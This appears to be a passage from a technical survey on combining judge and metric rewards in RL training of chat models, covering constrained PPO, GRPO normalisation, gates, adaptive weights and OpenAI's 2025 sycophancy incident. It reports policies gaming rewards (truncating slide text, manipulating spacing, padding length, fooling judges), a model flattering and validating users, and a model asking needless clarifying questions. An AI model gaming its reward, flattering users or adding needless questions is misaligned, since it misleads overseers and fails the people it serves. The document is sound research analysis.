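| ξ-PPO | closeness to the original model | exactly the target | best by a small margin |

For ordinary PPO, the team tried ten pairs of weights and kept the best, 0.5 for METEOR and 1.0 for intent. They also used ten runs to find targets for ξ-PPO, so the comparison was fair in this respect. ξ-PPO was also more stable when training lasted three times as long as the PPO weights had been tuned for. However, in one long run it lost control of METEOR after about twice the normal length, and the evaluation score dropped.

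PPO-SAT shows why it matters that the conditions apply to averages. It penalises each reply by the squared distance between its scores and the targets. A single reply's intent score is either 1 or 0, and the target is 0.48, so the intent penalty is 0.52², or 0.27, for the right intent and 0.48², or 0.23, for the wrong one. This slightly favours the wrong intent, which may be one reason PPO-SAT did worse.

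Targets set 10% lower or higher (0.207 or 0.253 for METEOR, instead of 0.23) gave worse results. With the lower targets, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. With the higher ones, training kept optimizing METEOR and intent past the point where they helped. The proxy points from the separate runs also did worse than the joint ones. A developer using this method would need to know the targets quite precisely.

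The sample replies give reason to doubt the evaluation score. In one conversation, a doctor tells a patient with a sore throat that he or she needs an examination, and the real patient says to go ahead. The ξ-PPO policy, speaking as the patient, asks about the doctor's condition and whether there is any fever. This reply scored 0.70, the highest of the six methods shown. The μ-PPO policy's reply, which asks what is wrong with the doctor's food, scored 0.67, and ordinary PPO's reply, also poor, scored 0.64. The experiment is decent evidence that constraints can hold scores at chosen values, but weak evidence that they improve conversation.

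### What it costs to find the targets

Each run took eight to ten hours on one A100 GPU, so the ten preliminary runs took 80 to 100 GPU-hours. That is inexpensive for GPT-2, but ten runs would be a serious expense with a policy of billions of parameters and a judge running beside it.

The larger obstacle is the evaluation. The team measured the evaluation score 20 times in each of 10 runs, and found that five measurements per run gave a surface of roughly the same shape. If people had done the rating on the scale of the earlier study, with three raters for each of 100 replies, those 50 measurements would have required 15,000 ratings.

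To reduce the number of training runs, the team also tried searching for the targets during training. They began with three pairs of targets close to the original model's scores. They trained the policy until it reached each pair, then measured its evaluation score. A search procedure called Nelder–Mead then replaced the worst pair with a new one, usually on the opposite side of the other two, and the process repeated. One run took about 20 hours and 256,000 steps. Ordinary PPO needed about 1.4 million steps across ten tuning runs and a final run, and scored lower.

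The search sometimes settled on a pair of targets that was better than nearby pairs but not the best overall. Moskovitz and colleagues also note that the range of reachable targets was small, so the starting pairs had a fair chance of being good already. When they repeated the test with BLEU as an additional reward, their method again beat PPO with one-third of the training steps. This test is less independent because BLEU was already one of the six metrics in the evaluation score.

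### Later methods and objections

The need for a trusted evaluation was the first thing that later work tried to remove. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, took the targets from examples of good responses. Their method scores a human-written response to each prompt and rewards the policy for getting the same score, neither higher nor lower:

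r = −(score of the policy's response − score of the example)²

They tested the new method on summaries, using a reward model and a length penalty. The example summaries averaged 4.14 on the reward model and 40 tokens in length. The new method reached 4.23 and 39 tokens with no weights to tune. A weighted sum reached 4.68 and 50 tokens after the team had searched for the best weight. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge rated the two methods' summaries about equally close to the examples.

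This method would not have worked for the DailyDialog reward. METEOR and the intent match both compare a reply with the example, so the example itself would score close to 1 on both. With targets that high, the policy would be back to maximising the scores. The method suits scores that need no reference, including most judges' scores, but it also limits the policy to the level of the examples.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. A target limits how high a score may go but doesn't account for which replies the scorer can judge reliably. Two policies can have the same average score even if one writes ordinary replies and the other writes strange ones that the scorer overrates. Keeping the policy close to the original model helps, but it also rules out good replies that differ more from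 the original model's.

Dai and colleagues measured how often a reward model agreed with a stronger one about which of two responses was better. It agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the responses used only words that its training data made plausible in their context, and on 58.1% when they did not. Their method gives the lowest possible value to any token outside that data and leaves other values unchanged. In their experiments it beat several alternatives, including the constraints of Moskovitz and colleagues. The method needs the scorer's training data, which a developer who rents a commercial judge won't have.

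*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, by Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), addresses unstable weights. The multiplier reacts to scores the policy has already reached, so it tends to overshoot, like a heater that switches off only after the room is too hot. In theory, the average over a whole run settles at the right place, but developers release the last version of the policy.

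Li, Ju and Shroff illustrate the problem with a game in which one player changes x to raise the product x × y, and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take steps of 0.1 times the slope, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by √1.01, and after 100 rounds they are 64% further away than when they started. The remedy is for each player to predict the other's next move and correct for it. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the last version then reaches the solution, but for neural networks they can only show that it gets near.

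Under GRPO, unlike PPO, METEOR's weight can cancel out. This happens when all replies in a group have the same intent, so that only METEOR separates them. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the weight, and a weight of 0.38 gives the same advantages as a weight of 0.01. If the weight drops just below zero, all the advantages change sign at once. The multiplier was meant to gradually reduce the pressure to raise METEOR, but it can't in such groups.

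When several scores vary, the distortion is less extreme but harder to predict, because changing one multiplier changes the shared standard deviation and therefore the influence of every other score. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They normalise each score separately before applying the multipliers, and report that the policy then kept to its constraints better in a grid game, a driving simulation and mathematics problems. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does not divide by the standard deviation. Its multipliers rise when agents overspend their budget more often than a permitted rate and fall when they overspend less often.

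Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to stop a score from rising too far, whereas later developers usually use them to keep one from falling too low. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), the policy maximises a safety score while keeping its helpfulness score above a minimum. The original policy missed that minimum by 0.24, and the trained one met it on new prompts while also scoring higher on safety. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a similar method for GRPO, in which every multiplier starts at zero and can't go below it. A minimum is easier to set than a maximum because the developer can decide what is acceptable without first finding out where quality peaks, but it doesn't stop a score from going too high.

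*What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a conversational model that suggests further edits to a user's image and is trained with five rewards. The weights for length and diversity change during training according to how far the latest suggestions are from the length and diversity targets, and the other three weights stay fixed. The developers capped the diversity weight because too much pressure to vary its suggestions could make the model invent objects unrelated to the picture, which a rule based only on the diversity score would not detect.

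Fixed weights are still common. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a fixed weighted sum as a standard approach when GRPO has several rewards. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its reward from a Lagrangian but sets the multipliers by hand and never updates them. The paper describes the result as a weighted sum that does not guarantee that the policy meets any constraint.

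## Adding judge and metric scores together in chat training

How much each score counts in a composite reward depends on more than its weight. Under GRPO, the score that varies more among responses to the same prompt has more influence, and policies tend to raise whichever score is easiest to raise, even if another falls. Developers have tried normalising each score separately, counting one score only when another is high enough, and changing the weights during training. Each method helped in some experiments, but most of the experiments were on mathematics, programming or tool use. One chat model trained on a composite reward improved on every part of it and pleased its users, but it also began to ask needless questions.

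### Four responses and two scores

Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt, and both a judge and a fixed metric such as METEOR score them. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would compute under four rules for combining the scores.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Metric's score | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Advantage with an equal-weight sum | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
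| Advantage with each score normalised first | −0.11 | +0.86 | −0.86 | +0.11 |
| Advantage with a product | −1.19 | +0.92 | −0.79 | +1.05 |
| Advantage if the metric counts only when the judge gives at least 0.75 | 0 | +1.63 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

With equal weights, the sums are 0.9, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.3, so training favours B and D. Their average judge score is 0.75, the same as for A and C, so the policy learns to raise the metric and learns nothing from the judge. A score's influence on the sum is its weight multiplied by its standard deviation, which is about 0.21 for the metric and 0.05 for the judge. Equal weights therefore give the metric about four times the influence. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, warns of the same effect.

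A developer could give the judge four times the weight, but the spreads differ from prompt to prompt. Where the judge's scores vary widely and the metric's hardly vary, that weight would leave the metric with almost no influence. Putting both scores on the same scale doesn't solve the problem either. *CogEvol* (2026), which covers a system for generating teaching material, rewards slides with 0.6 times a visual judge's score plus 0.4 times a rule-based score, both from 0 to 5. If the judge gave almost every slide a 4 while the rule-based scores ran from 1 to 5, the rule-based score would have more influence despite its smaller weight.

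The metric score can also rise while the judge's score falls. Suppose the policy starts producing a fifth kind of response, with so many phrases from the reference that the metric gives it 0.9, but so badly written that the judge gives it 0.5. Its total of 1.4 is the highest of the five, and in a group with the other four it gets an advantage of +1.11, so training makes it more common. If every response comes to look like it, a developer who plots only the total will see steady improvement, because the average total rises from 1.1 to 1.4 even though the judge's average falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

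### Normalising each score first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed normalising each score separately before adding them. (This Liu works with Nvidia and did not lead either of the earlier studies by a Liu.) Within each group, the method applies GRPO's usual formula to every score by itself. It then adds the resulting advantages, A_1 to A_n, with the developer's weights:

A = w_1·A_1 + … + w_n·A_n

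Finally, it rescales A across the whole batch, so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger. The table shows the average of the two normalised scores before this rescaling.

Separate normalisation gives the judge and the metric equal weight in every group. B, which does well on both, now has a clear lead, and the badly written fifth response would get −0.15 instead of +1.11. Normalising changes the rate at which the policy can trade one score for the other, but it does not prevent the trade. D scores 0.1 lower than A with the judge and 0.5 higher with the metric, and it still has the higher advantage.

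Separate normalisation also has a drawback when a score barely varies. If the judge had given 0.80, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.79, its normalised scores would be exactly the same as before. The difference of 0.01, even if it were only noise, would then supply half of the training signal, whereas in a plain sum it would hardly matter.

Liu and colleagues start from a different problem. GRPO discards information when it normalises the sum of several rewards. Suppose two responses each receive two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first response fails both. Whether the second passes one or both, GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size). Normalising each reward separately before adding them gives ±0.71 if the second response passes one and ±1.41 if it passes both.

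The team tested this on tool calling, with one reward for the format of the output and another for calling the right tools. Averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, accuracy was 32.8% with separate normalisation and 30.2% with ordinary GRPO, and 80.7% and 76.3% of outputs, respectively, were correctly formatted. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, separate normalisation raised accuracy by 1.7 points and correct formatting by 0.6. Only removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted outputs.

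### When one score is easier to raise

A second experiment, on competition mathematics, used two conflicting rewards. An answer earned 1 for being correct and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit is much easier than being correct, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to do it within about 100 steps with either method of normalisation. Meanwhile, the correctness reward dropped. It later recovered, more so with separate normalisation, but with ordinary GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

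The team trained a seven-billion-parameter policy with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, reducing the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers under GRPO by less than half a point, although a lower weight should have made the policy prioritize correctness. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty. GRPO can make the problem worse by the same mechanism that cancelled METEOR's weight when all replies had the same intent. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on length.

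A gate, in which one score counts only if another is high enough, worked better. The team gave the length reward only to correct answers, so a short wrong answer earned nothing. The table shows AIME results for the seven-billion-parameter policy. Before training, it solved 55.4% of problems, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded 4,000 tokens.

| Length reward | GRPO, correct | GRPO, too long | Separate normalisation, correct | Separate normalisation, too long |
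|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct short answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, both methods made the policy worse at the problems than before training. With the gate, separate normalisation made it slightly better and still shortened most answers. These differences are small. This AIME set has only 30 problems, so with 16 attempts at each, the 2.9 points between the two methods without the gate amount to 14 answers out of 480. On the easier MATH benchmark, all four trained versions scored within a point of each other. With the gate, however, lowering the weight on length made overlong answers steadily more common, as expected.

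### Products and other gates

Multiplying the scores does not correct for their unequal spreads, though it resembles a softer gate in that a response scoring zero on either one gets no reward. In the example, D still ranks first, because the metric's scores differ by a factor of six and the judge's by a factor of only 1.14. The badly written fifth response would rank even higher, with 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 against D's 0.42. The harmonic mean, which is related to the product, worked for Ryu and colleagues on medical answers, but they used it to combine a rubric score with the share of useful sentences, both from the same judge.

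With a gate at 0.75 on the judge's score, only A and B receive the metric's reward. B gets a large advantage, D does no better than C, and the fifth response would rank last. However, a small change in the judge's score near the threshold can cause a large change in reward. If noise moved the judge's score for B from 0.8 to 0.74, B's reward would drop from 1.3 to 0.74. A gate also concentrates optimization on the score that opens it. That was safe in the mathematics experiment, where an exact check of the answer opened the gate, but when a judge's score opens it, a policy that learns to fool the judge receives the other reward as well.

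In *BaseReward* (2025), a response that passes an exact check against the known answer earns 1. Any other response earns a reward model's score, mapped to between 0 and 1, so no wrong answer can outscore a right one. For a policy that answered questions about images, this rule beat the exact check alone on all nine reported measures, by 0.6 to 7.6 points. The rule is appealing for mixed training data, but it needs a known answer, and few chat prompts have one.

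In pairwise judging on open-ended tasks, *SERL* (2025) counts the judge's verdict only when the two responses are of similar length, and it rewards a shorter winner more than a longer one. A response therefore can't win by being much longer than the other. The policy could still lengthen all its responses together, although the bonus for shorter winners works against this.

### Weights that follow the scores

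A developer can let the weights change in response to the rewards instead of fixing them in advance. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *JudgePanel* with a rule called AdaReward, though they were training a judge rather than a chat model. The 14-billion-parameter judge learned to write out a discussion between several imagined evaluators before giving its verdict. It received separate rewards for a correct verdict, a useful discussion, efficient use of discussion and the right format.

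Each reward has a target, such as 0.95 for correct verdicts and 0.99 for format. Every five steps, the rule measures the gap δ between the target and the current average, and computes a provisional weight:

w' = w × (1 + 0.5δ) if the reward is below its target

w' = w × (1 + 0.1δ) if it is at or above its target

The rule keeps w' between 3 and 10 for correct verdicts and between 1 and 4 for the rest. The new weight is 0.3w + 0.7w', which smooths the change. These weights then multiply separately normalised advantages, as in GDPO.

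Suppose the weight on correct verdicts is 5 and their average reward is 0.75, a gap of 0.20 from the target. Then w' is 5 × 1.10 = 5.5 and the new weight is 1.5 + 3.85 = 5.35. If the gap stays the same, the weight comes close to its ceiling of 10 after ten updates, or 50 steps. Weights fall much more slowly. The format reward can't exceed 1, so it can be at most 0.01 above its target, and its weight can fall by at most 0.07% per update. The rule therefore changes the balance between rewards mainly by raising the weights of those below their targets.

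Adaptive weights raised the judge's accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 85.0% to 87.5% on RM-Bench, two collections of response pairs with known winners. With ordinary GRPO, they raised accuracy by 2.5 and 1.7 points. These are single figures with no measure of variation between runs.

The rule would carry over to a chat model, but it is risky because it raises the weight on a low score whatever the cause. If a judge rarely gives high marks, or if good answers share few words with the reference, the weight on that score rises to its maximum. Unlike the Lagrange multipliers in Moskovitz and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the weights also can't become negative, so the rule doesn't stop a score from rising past the point where it helps.

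Qian and colleagues also describe a method by Lu and colleagues that adjusts weights to find good compromises between several goals. A compromise is on the Pareto front if no other available policy is at least as good on every goal and better on one. The hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of policies covers. If two saved versions of a policy score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6) on two goals, the rectangles from zero to these points together cover an area of 0.42. A third version at (0.7, 0.5) doesn't beat either of them on both goals, but it fills a gap between them and raises the area to 0.44.

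One form of Lu and colleagues' method uses the hypervolume to adjust the weights. Another computes a separate gradient for each goal, which Qian and colleagues consider computationally demanding. Both forms find a range of compromises, and the developer still has to choose among them. Neither checks whether the scores are accurate, so a policy that games the judge would appear to extend the Pareto front.

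### CollabLLM and simulated conversations

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of a mixed reward in conversation. The aim was to train a model that asks about a vague request instead of guessing. Ordinary rewards discourage this. If a user asks for a program and the model replies with a question, the task score is zero because the reply contains no program.

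The team therefore scored each reply by what might follow it. GPT-4o-mini played the user and continued the conversation for up to two more turns. The team sampled three continuations for each reply and averaged their rewards. That adds the cost of writing the continuations to the cost of judging them. The reward for a conversation was

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

For documents, the task score was the BLEU overlap between the finished text and a real article. For programs, it was the share of tests passed, and for mathematics, it was a judge's verdict on the final answer. A judge also rated interactivity from 0 to 1. The length penalty used a λ of 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for the other tasks, so 1,000 tokens lowered the reward by 0.1 or 0.5.

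The policy was Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares it before training with two versions, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO on pairs of replies that the policy generated during training. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Documents, BLEU | Documents, interactivity | Code, tests passed | Code, interactivity | Mathematics, correct | Mathematics, interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
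| Untrained | 32.2 | 46.0 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 44.0 |
| Untrained, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 62.0 | 11.0 | 33.7 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 52.0 |
| DPO | 36.8 | 92.0 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 60.0 |

Every score rose and conversations became shorter, so the policy did not have to give up one part of the reward for another. But the parts contributed very unequally. In document writing, the DPO version gained 0.046 in BLEU over the untrained model, 0.46 in interactivity, and about 0.05 from using 490 fewer tokens. If the training rewards changed as these test scores did, the judge's interactivity score accounted for more than four fifths of the total gain, so the judge outweighed the metric here although the formula gives them equal weight.

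The cap on the length penalty has a similar side effect. For code and mathematics, the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens, and further tokens add nothing to it. The model's replies averaged between 2,370 and 3,400 tokens in total per mathematics conversation, so the penalty probably no longer discouraged length towards the end of many conversations.

The judge's instructions reserve the top rating for an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. Wu and colleagues also tested the model trained on programming on a set of general questions, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training. But it answered only 72.3% of the unambiguous questions directly, down from 90.4%, and asked for clarification on the rest. A strong reward for interactivity would be expected to produce this behavior, though it may not be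 gaming in the strict sense.

People still liked the result. In a study, 201 participants each wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of three anonymous assistants: the trained model, the untrained model, or the untrained model told to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the untrained one, and participants spent 10.4% less time. Some complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. This is far better evidence than a judge's score, but it does not show that the mix was necessary, because no participant tried a version trained on the task score alone or on interactivity alone.

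### The heart-medicine reward

Ahmadi and colleagues call one of the rewards for their heart-medicine model "hybrid". It doesn't mix a judge with a metric, because every part comes from the same judge's verdicts on the rubric. With s as the share of positive points that a response earns and ρ as the share of penalty points that it incurs, the reward is

r = max(0, 15s − 4.5ρ) + 5 if the response is perfect

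A response that earns 80% of the positive points and incurs a quarter of the penalty points gets 12 − 1.125, or about 10.9. One that earns 95% of the positive points with no penalties gets 14.25, and a perfect one gets 20.

The second reward is a product:

r = 20 × max(0, s − 0.5ρ)^1.2 × (1 + 0.2 × log(1 + n)/log 26)

Here n is the number of criteria in the rubric. The team added the last factor so that good answers to prompts with long rubrics would produce stronger updates, and credits it with much of the improvement. But all six responses to a prompt share the same rubric, so they also share the same factor. GRPO, as the team describes it, divides by the standard deviation of the group. The factor therefore cancels, as the total rubric weight did for Gunjal and colleagues, and gives no extra emphasis to prompts with long rubrics.

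Ahmadi and colleagues compared both rewards with the two designs from *Rubrics as Rewards*, on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.362 | 5.4 seconds |
| Weighted sum with fixed categories | 0.396 | 6.2 seconds |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 0.412 | 6.2 seconds |
| Hybrid | 0.498 | 9.7 seconds |
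| Product with rubric size | 0.502 | 9.9 seconds |

The last two rewards were clearly better than the others and indistinguishable from each other. The team's main explanation is that GRPO needs rewards that differ within a group. A reward for perfect responses only would have been non-zero for just 21 of 6,000 training responses, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups could have provided a training signal. The hybrid reward was non-zero for 62% of the responses.

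That is a good argument against all-or-nothing rewards, but it doesn't explain the results in the table, because the weighted sum also gives partial credit. Another variant, which the team calls the neural reward, was non-zero for every response and varied more than the hybrid reward, yet it brought no significant improvement over imitation. The policies trained with the two successful rewards took over 50% longer to answer than the other trained policies, which suggests that their answers were longer. The team offers this as a partial explanation, since longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion.

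The evaluation can't answer the question, because the training judge, gpt-oss-120b, also graded the test. It was instructed to check whether the response's final answer matched the "correct answer", and the criterion was filled in as that answer. This wording suits questions with short answers better than a criterion such as avoiding unsafe advice.

A clinician reviewed 56 answers from the policy trained with the product reward. She rated 61% of them clinically acceptable and one unsafe. She also judged that acting on eight of the answers without further advice could cause serious or life-threatening harm. The most common fault was failing to ask for missing information. She did not review answers from the other policies, so her ratings cannot show how the reward affected the answers.

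### Preventing gaming or moving it

To show that a mix prevents gaming, a team would have to train the same chat model on each score alone and on the mix, and have people rate the answers. No one has run that test on any of these mixes. Most of the evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own training.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), which describes an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5, gives the most encouraging account. The developers used GRPO to train the model to follow instructions, with a reward that combined fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. Scores on a separate instruction-following benchmark rose with the reward, whereas gaming would normally make the two diverge. But no comparison run used only one of the three signals, and instructions such as a word limit are easier to check than the quality of a conversation.

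*GLM-5* describes a similar mix for general chat, intended to reduce errors, make replies empathetic and natural, and raise quality on particular tasks such as translation and role-play. The mix includes conventional reward models because their scores are steadier than a judge's. Simply adding the two scores would give the judge more influence because its scores vary more, and some of that variation would be noise. The description includes no weights, so it doesn't show how the team handled this. The developers also added answers written by human experts, because training only on model-written text tends to make replies wordy and formulaic.

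The same developers report clear gaming in a different task, making presentation slides. The reward combined rules about the slide's code, measurements of the finished layout and checks for odd empty spaces. The policy learned to cut off text that was too long and to manipulate spacing to get good measurements. The developers stopped this by repairing the software that rendered and measured the slides. Over the whole training programme, the share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92%. People preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of comparisons, but the two models differ in much more than this reward, so the preference is weak evidence of the repair's effect.

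In dialogue, the clearest case of gaming that changed form after a fix comes from Gandhi and colleagues, whose policies developed new ways to game the reward after the team added filters and a reward for suitable length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows how a correction can fail even without training. The paper examined a published method that estimates how much a reward model favours length and subtracts that amount. The method appeared to work, since the correlation between reward and length across all the responses to a set of chat prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

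Among responses to the same prompt, though, the correction strengthened the link to length in three of four leading reward models, which now favoured shorter answers. On school mathematics, all four ended up with a stronger preference for longer answers. These tests picked the best of several responses and did not train a policy. But GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, so a developer who checked only the overall correlation could start training with a bias that the correction had made worse.

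*MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes the same difficulty during training. Its judge gave long answers higher scores, which encouraged the policy to write longer answers without adding content. The developers first tried to fix the judge in advance by training it on responses of many lengths, adding examples designed to fool it and changing its architecture. The judge often seemed reliable in tests on fixed responses but still rewarded length once training began.

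They therefore monitored response length while the policy trained. When responses grew longer without getting better at the task, they immediately recalibrated the judge and continued training. They also made the reward less sensitive to extreme values, so that an unusually long answer could not earn an unusually high score. Unlike a length penalty with a fixed weight, recalibration repairs the score that the policy is exploiting and can be repeated when the policy changes. However, it depends on knowing what to monitor. Length is easy to measure, but tracking it would not necessarily reveal a policy that had learned to flatter the judge or invent rules, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments at Meta and Yale.

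## Two reward problems in ChatGPT

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users and agree with them too readily (sycophancy). A year later, OpenAI explained why its models had begun to mention goblins. The company linked both problems to reward signals it had combined with others. In the first case, the added signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, not from a judge. OpenAI does not say whether a language-model judge produced the signal in the second. It published no weights or comparison runs for either case, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each signal contributed. To study a related question, researchers at Meta have since trained the same small model 41 times, changing only the judge's rubric.

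### Thumbs-up as a reward

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains such a model to imitate good responses and then uses reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. In choosing the signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

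The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of its users. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one keeps its weight, because the new signal adds its own variation to the total reward.

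Ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a response because it agrees with them. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That explanation fits the later account but leaves out the primary signal.

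The case is reasonable evidence that one part of a combined reward can restrain another, and that adding a signal that seems sensible can upset the balance. It is weaker evidence against thumbs ratings in particular, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training a version of the update without the ratings. OpenAI also has not disclosed what the primary signal measures or whether a judge produces it.

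### Why the tests did not stop the launch

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared questions and conversations, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with users who set out to cause harm, whereas the sycophancy affected people asking for advice.

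The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model while the rest kept the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but this was weaker evidence of quality than it appeared, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good. In the over-optimisation experiments, a separate gold model revealed the fall in quality, but here the reward and the test both relied on users' immediate reactions.

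The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

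OpenAI then changed its launch review. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the review, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and proposed a trial phase that users could opt in to and give feedback before a launch.

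OpenAI also changed the reward. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main model had 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI does not say what assigned the score in training, or whether the same scorer produced the test results. If the same scorer was used for both, some of the improvement could come from the model learning that scorer's biases. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new reward.

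### What user preferences and memory might have contributed

OpenAI did not publish the ratings behind the April update, but two later studies examined similar preferences. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at two of OpenAI's reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew the company's policies better.

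The team trained another language model to write rubrics that would reproduce each reward model's choices. A judge used each rubric to compare pairs of responses, and the rubric earned more reward the more closely the judge's preferences matched the reward model's. The best rubrics gave a readable description of what the reward model favoured.

The rubrics for the ordinary users' reward model described a preference for accepting the user's premise and for a confident, affirming tone, and a strong preference for concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. The rubrics for the experts' model put more emphasis on accuracy and penalized excessive validation. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on the ordinary users' preferences could lead to the kind of failure seen in GPT-4o, but they do not say that OpenAI used this reward model for the April update. The rubrics for ordinary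 users matched the reward model on only about 76% of new pairs, so they describe it incompletely. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so differences between the people do not explain all of the contrast.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured the same tendency in three public human preference datasets. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or challenge. A language-model grader rated each response from strong challenge to explicit validation, and separately flagged inappropriate agreement.

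| Collection | Preferred response was more agreeable | Preferred response was less agreeable | Net lean towards inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +2.0 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +0.1 points |

People tended to prefer the more agreeable response, but much of that agreement was justified, and the preference for inappropriate agreement was small. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's ratings, because its users vote on answers to their own questions. In some situations, its users showed a much stronger preference for inappropriate agreement. When users made invalid claims about morality or other people, the more agreeable response had a net advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with a disadvantage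 of 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

These figures make OpenAI's account plausible but don't confirm it. A slight preference can matter in reinforcement learning, which applies it over thousands of steps, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these preferences.

They also tested the effect of giving models information about the user, which is relevant to the memory changes in the April update. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The test profiles were synthetic and unusually clear, so real memories probably have a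 smaller effect.

### How the goblins spread

In its first statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI had promised to let users choose among several personalities. The goblins came from training for one of those personalities, "Nerdy".

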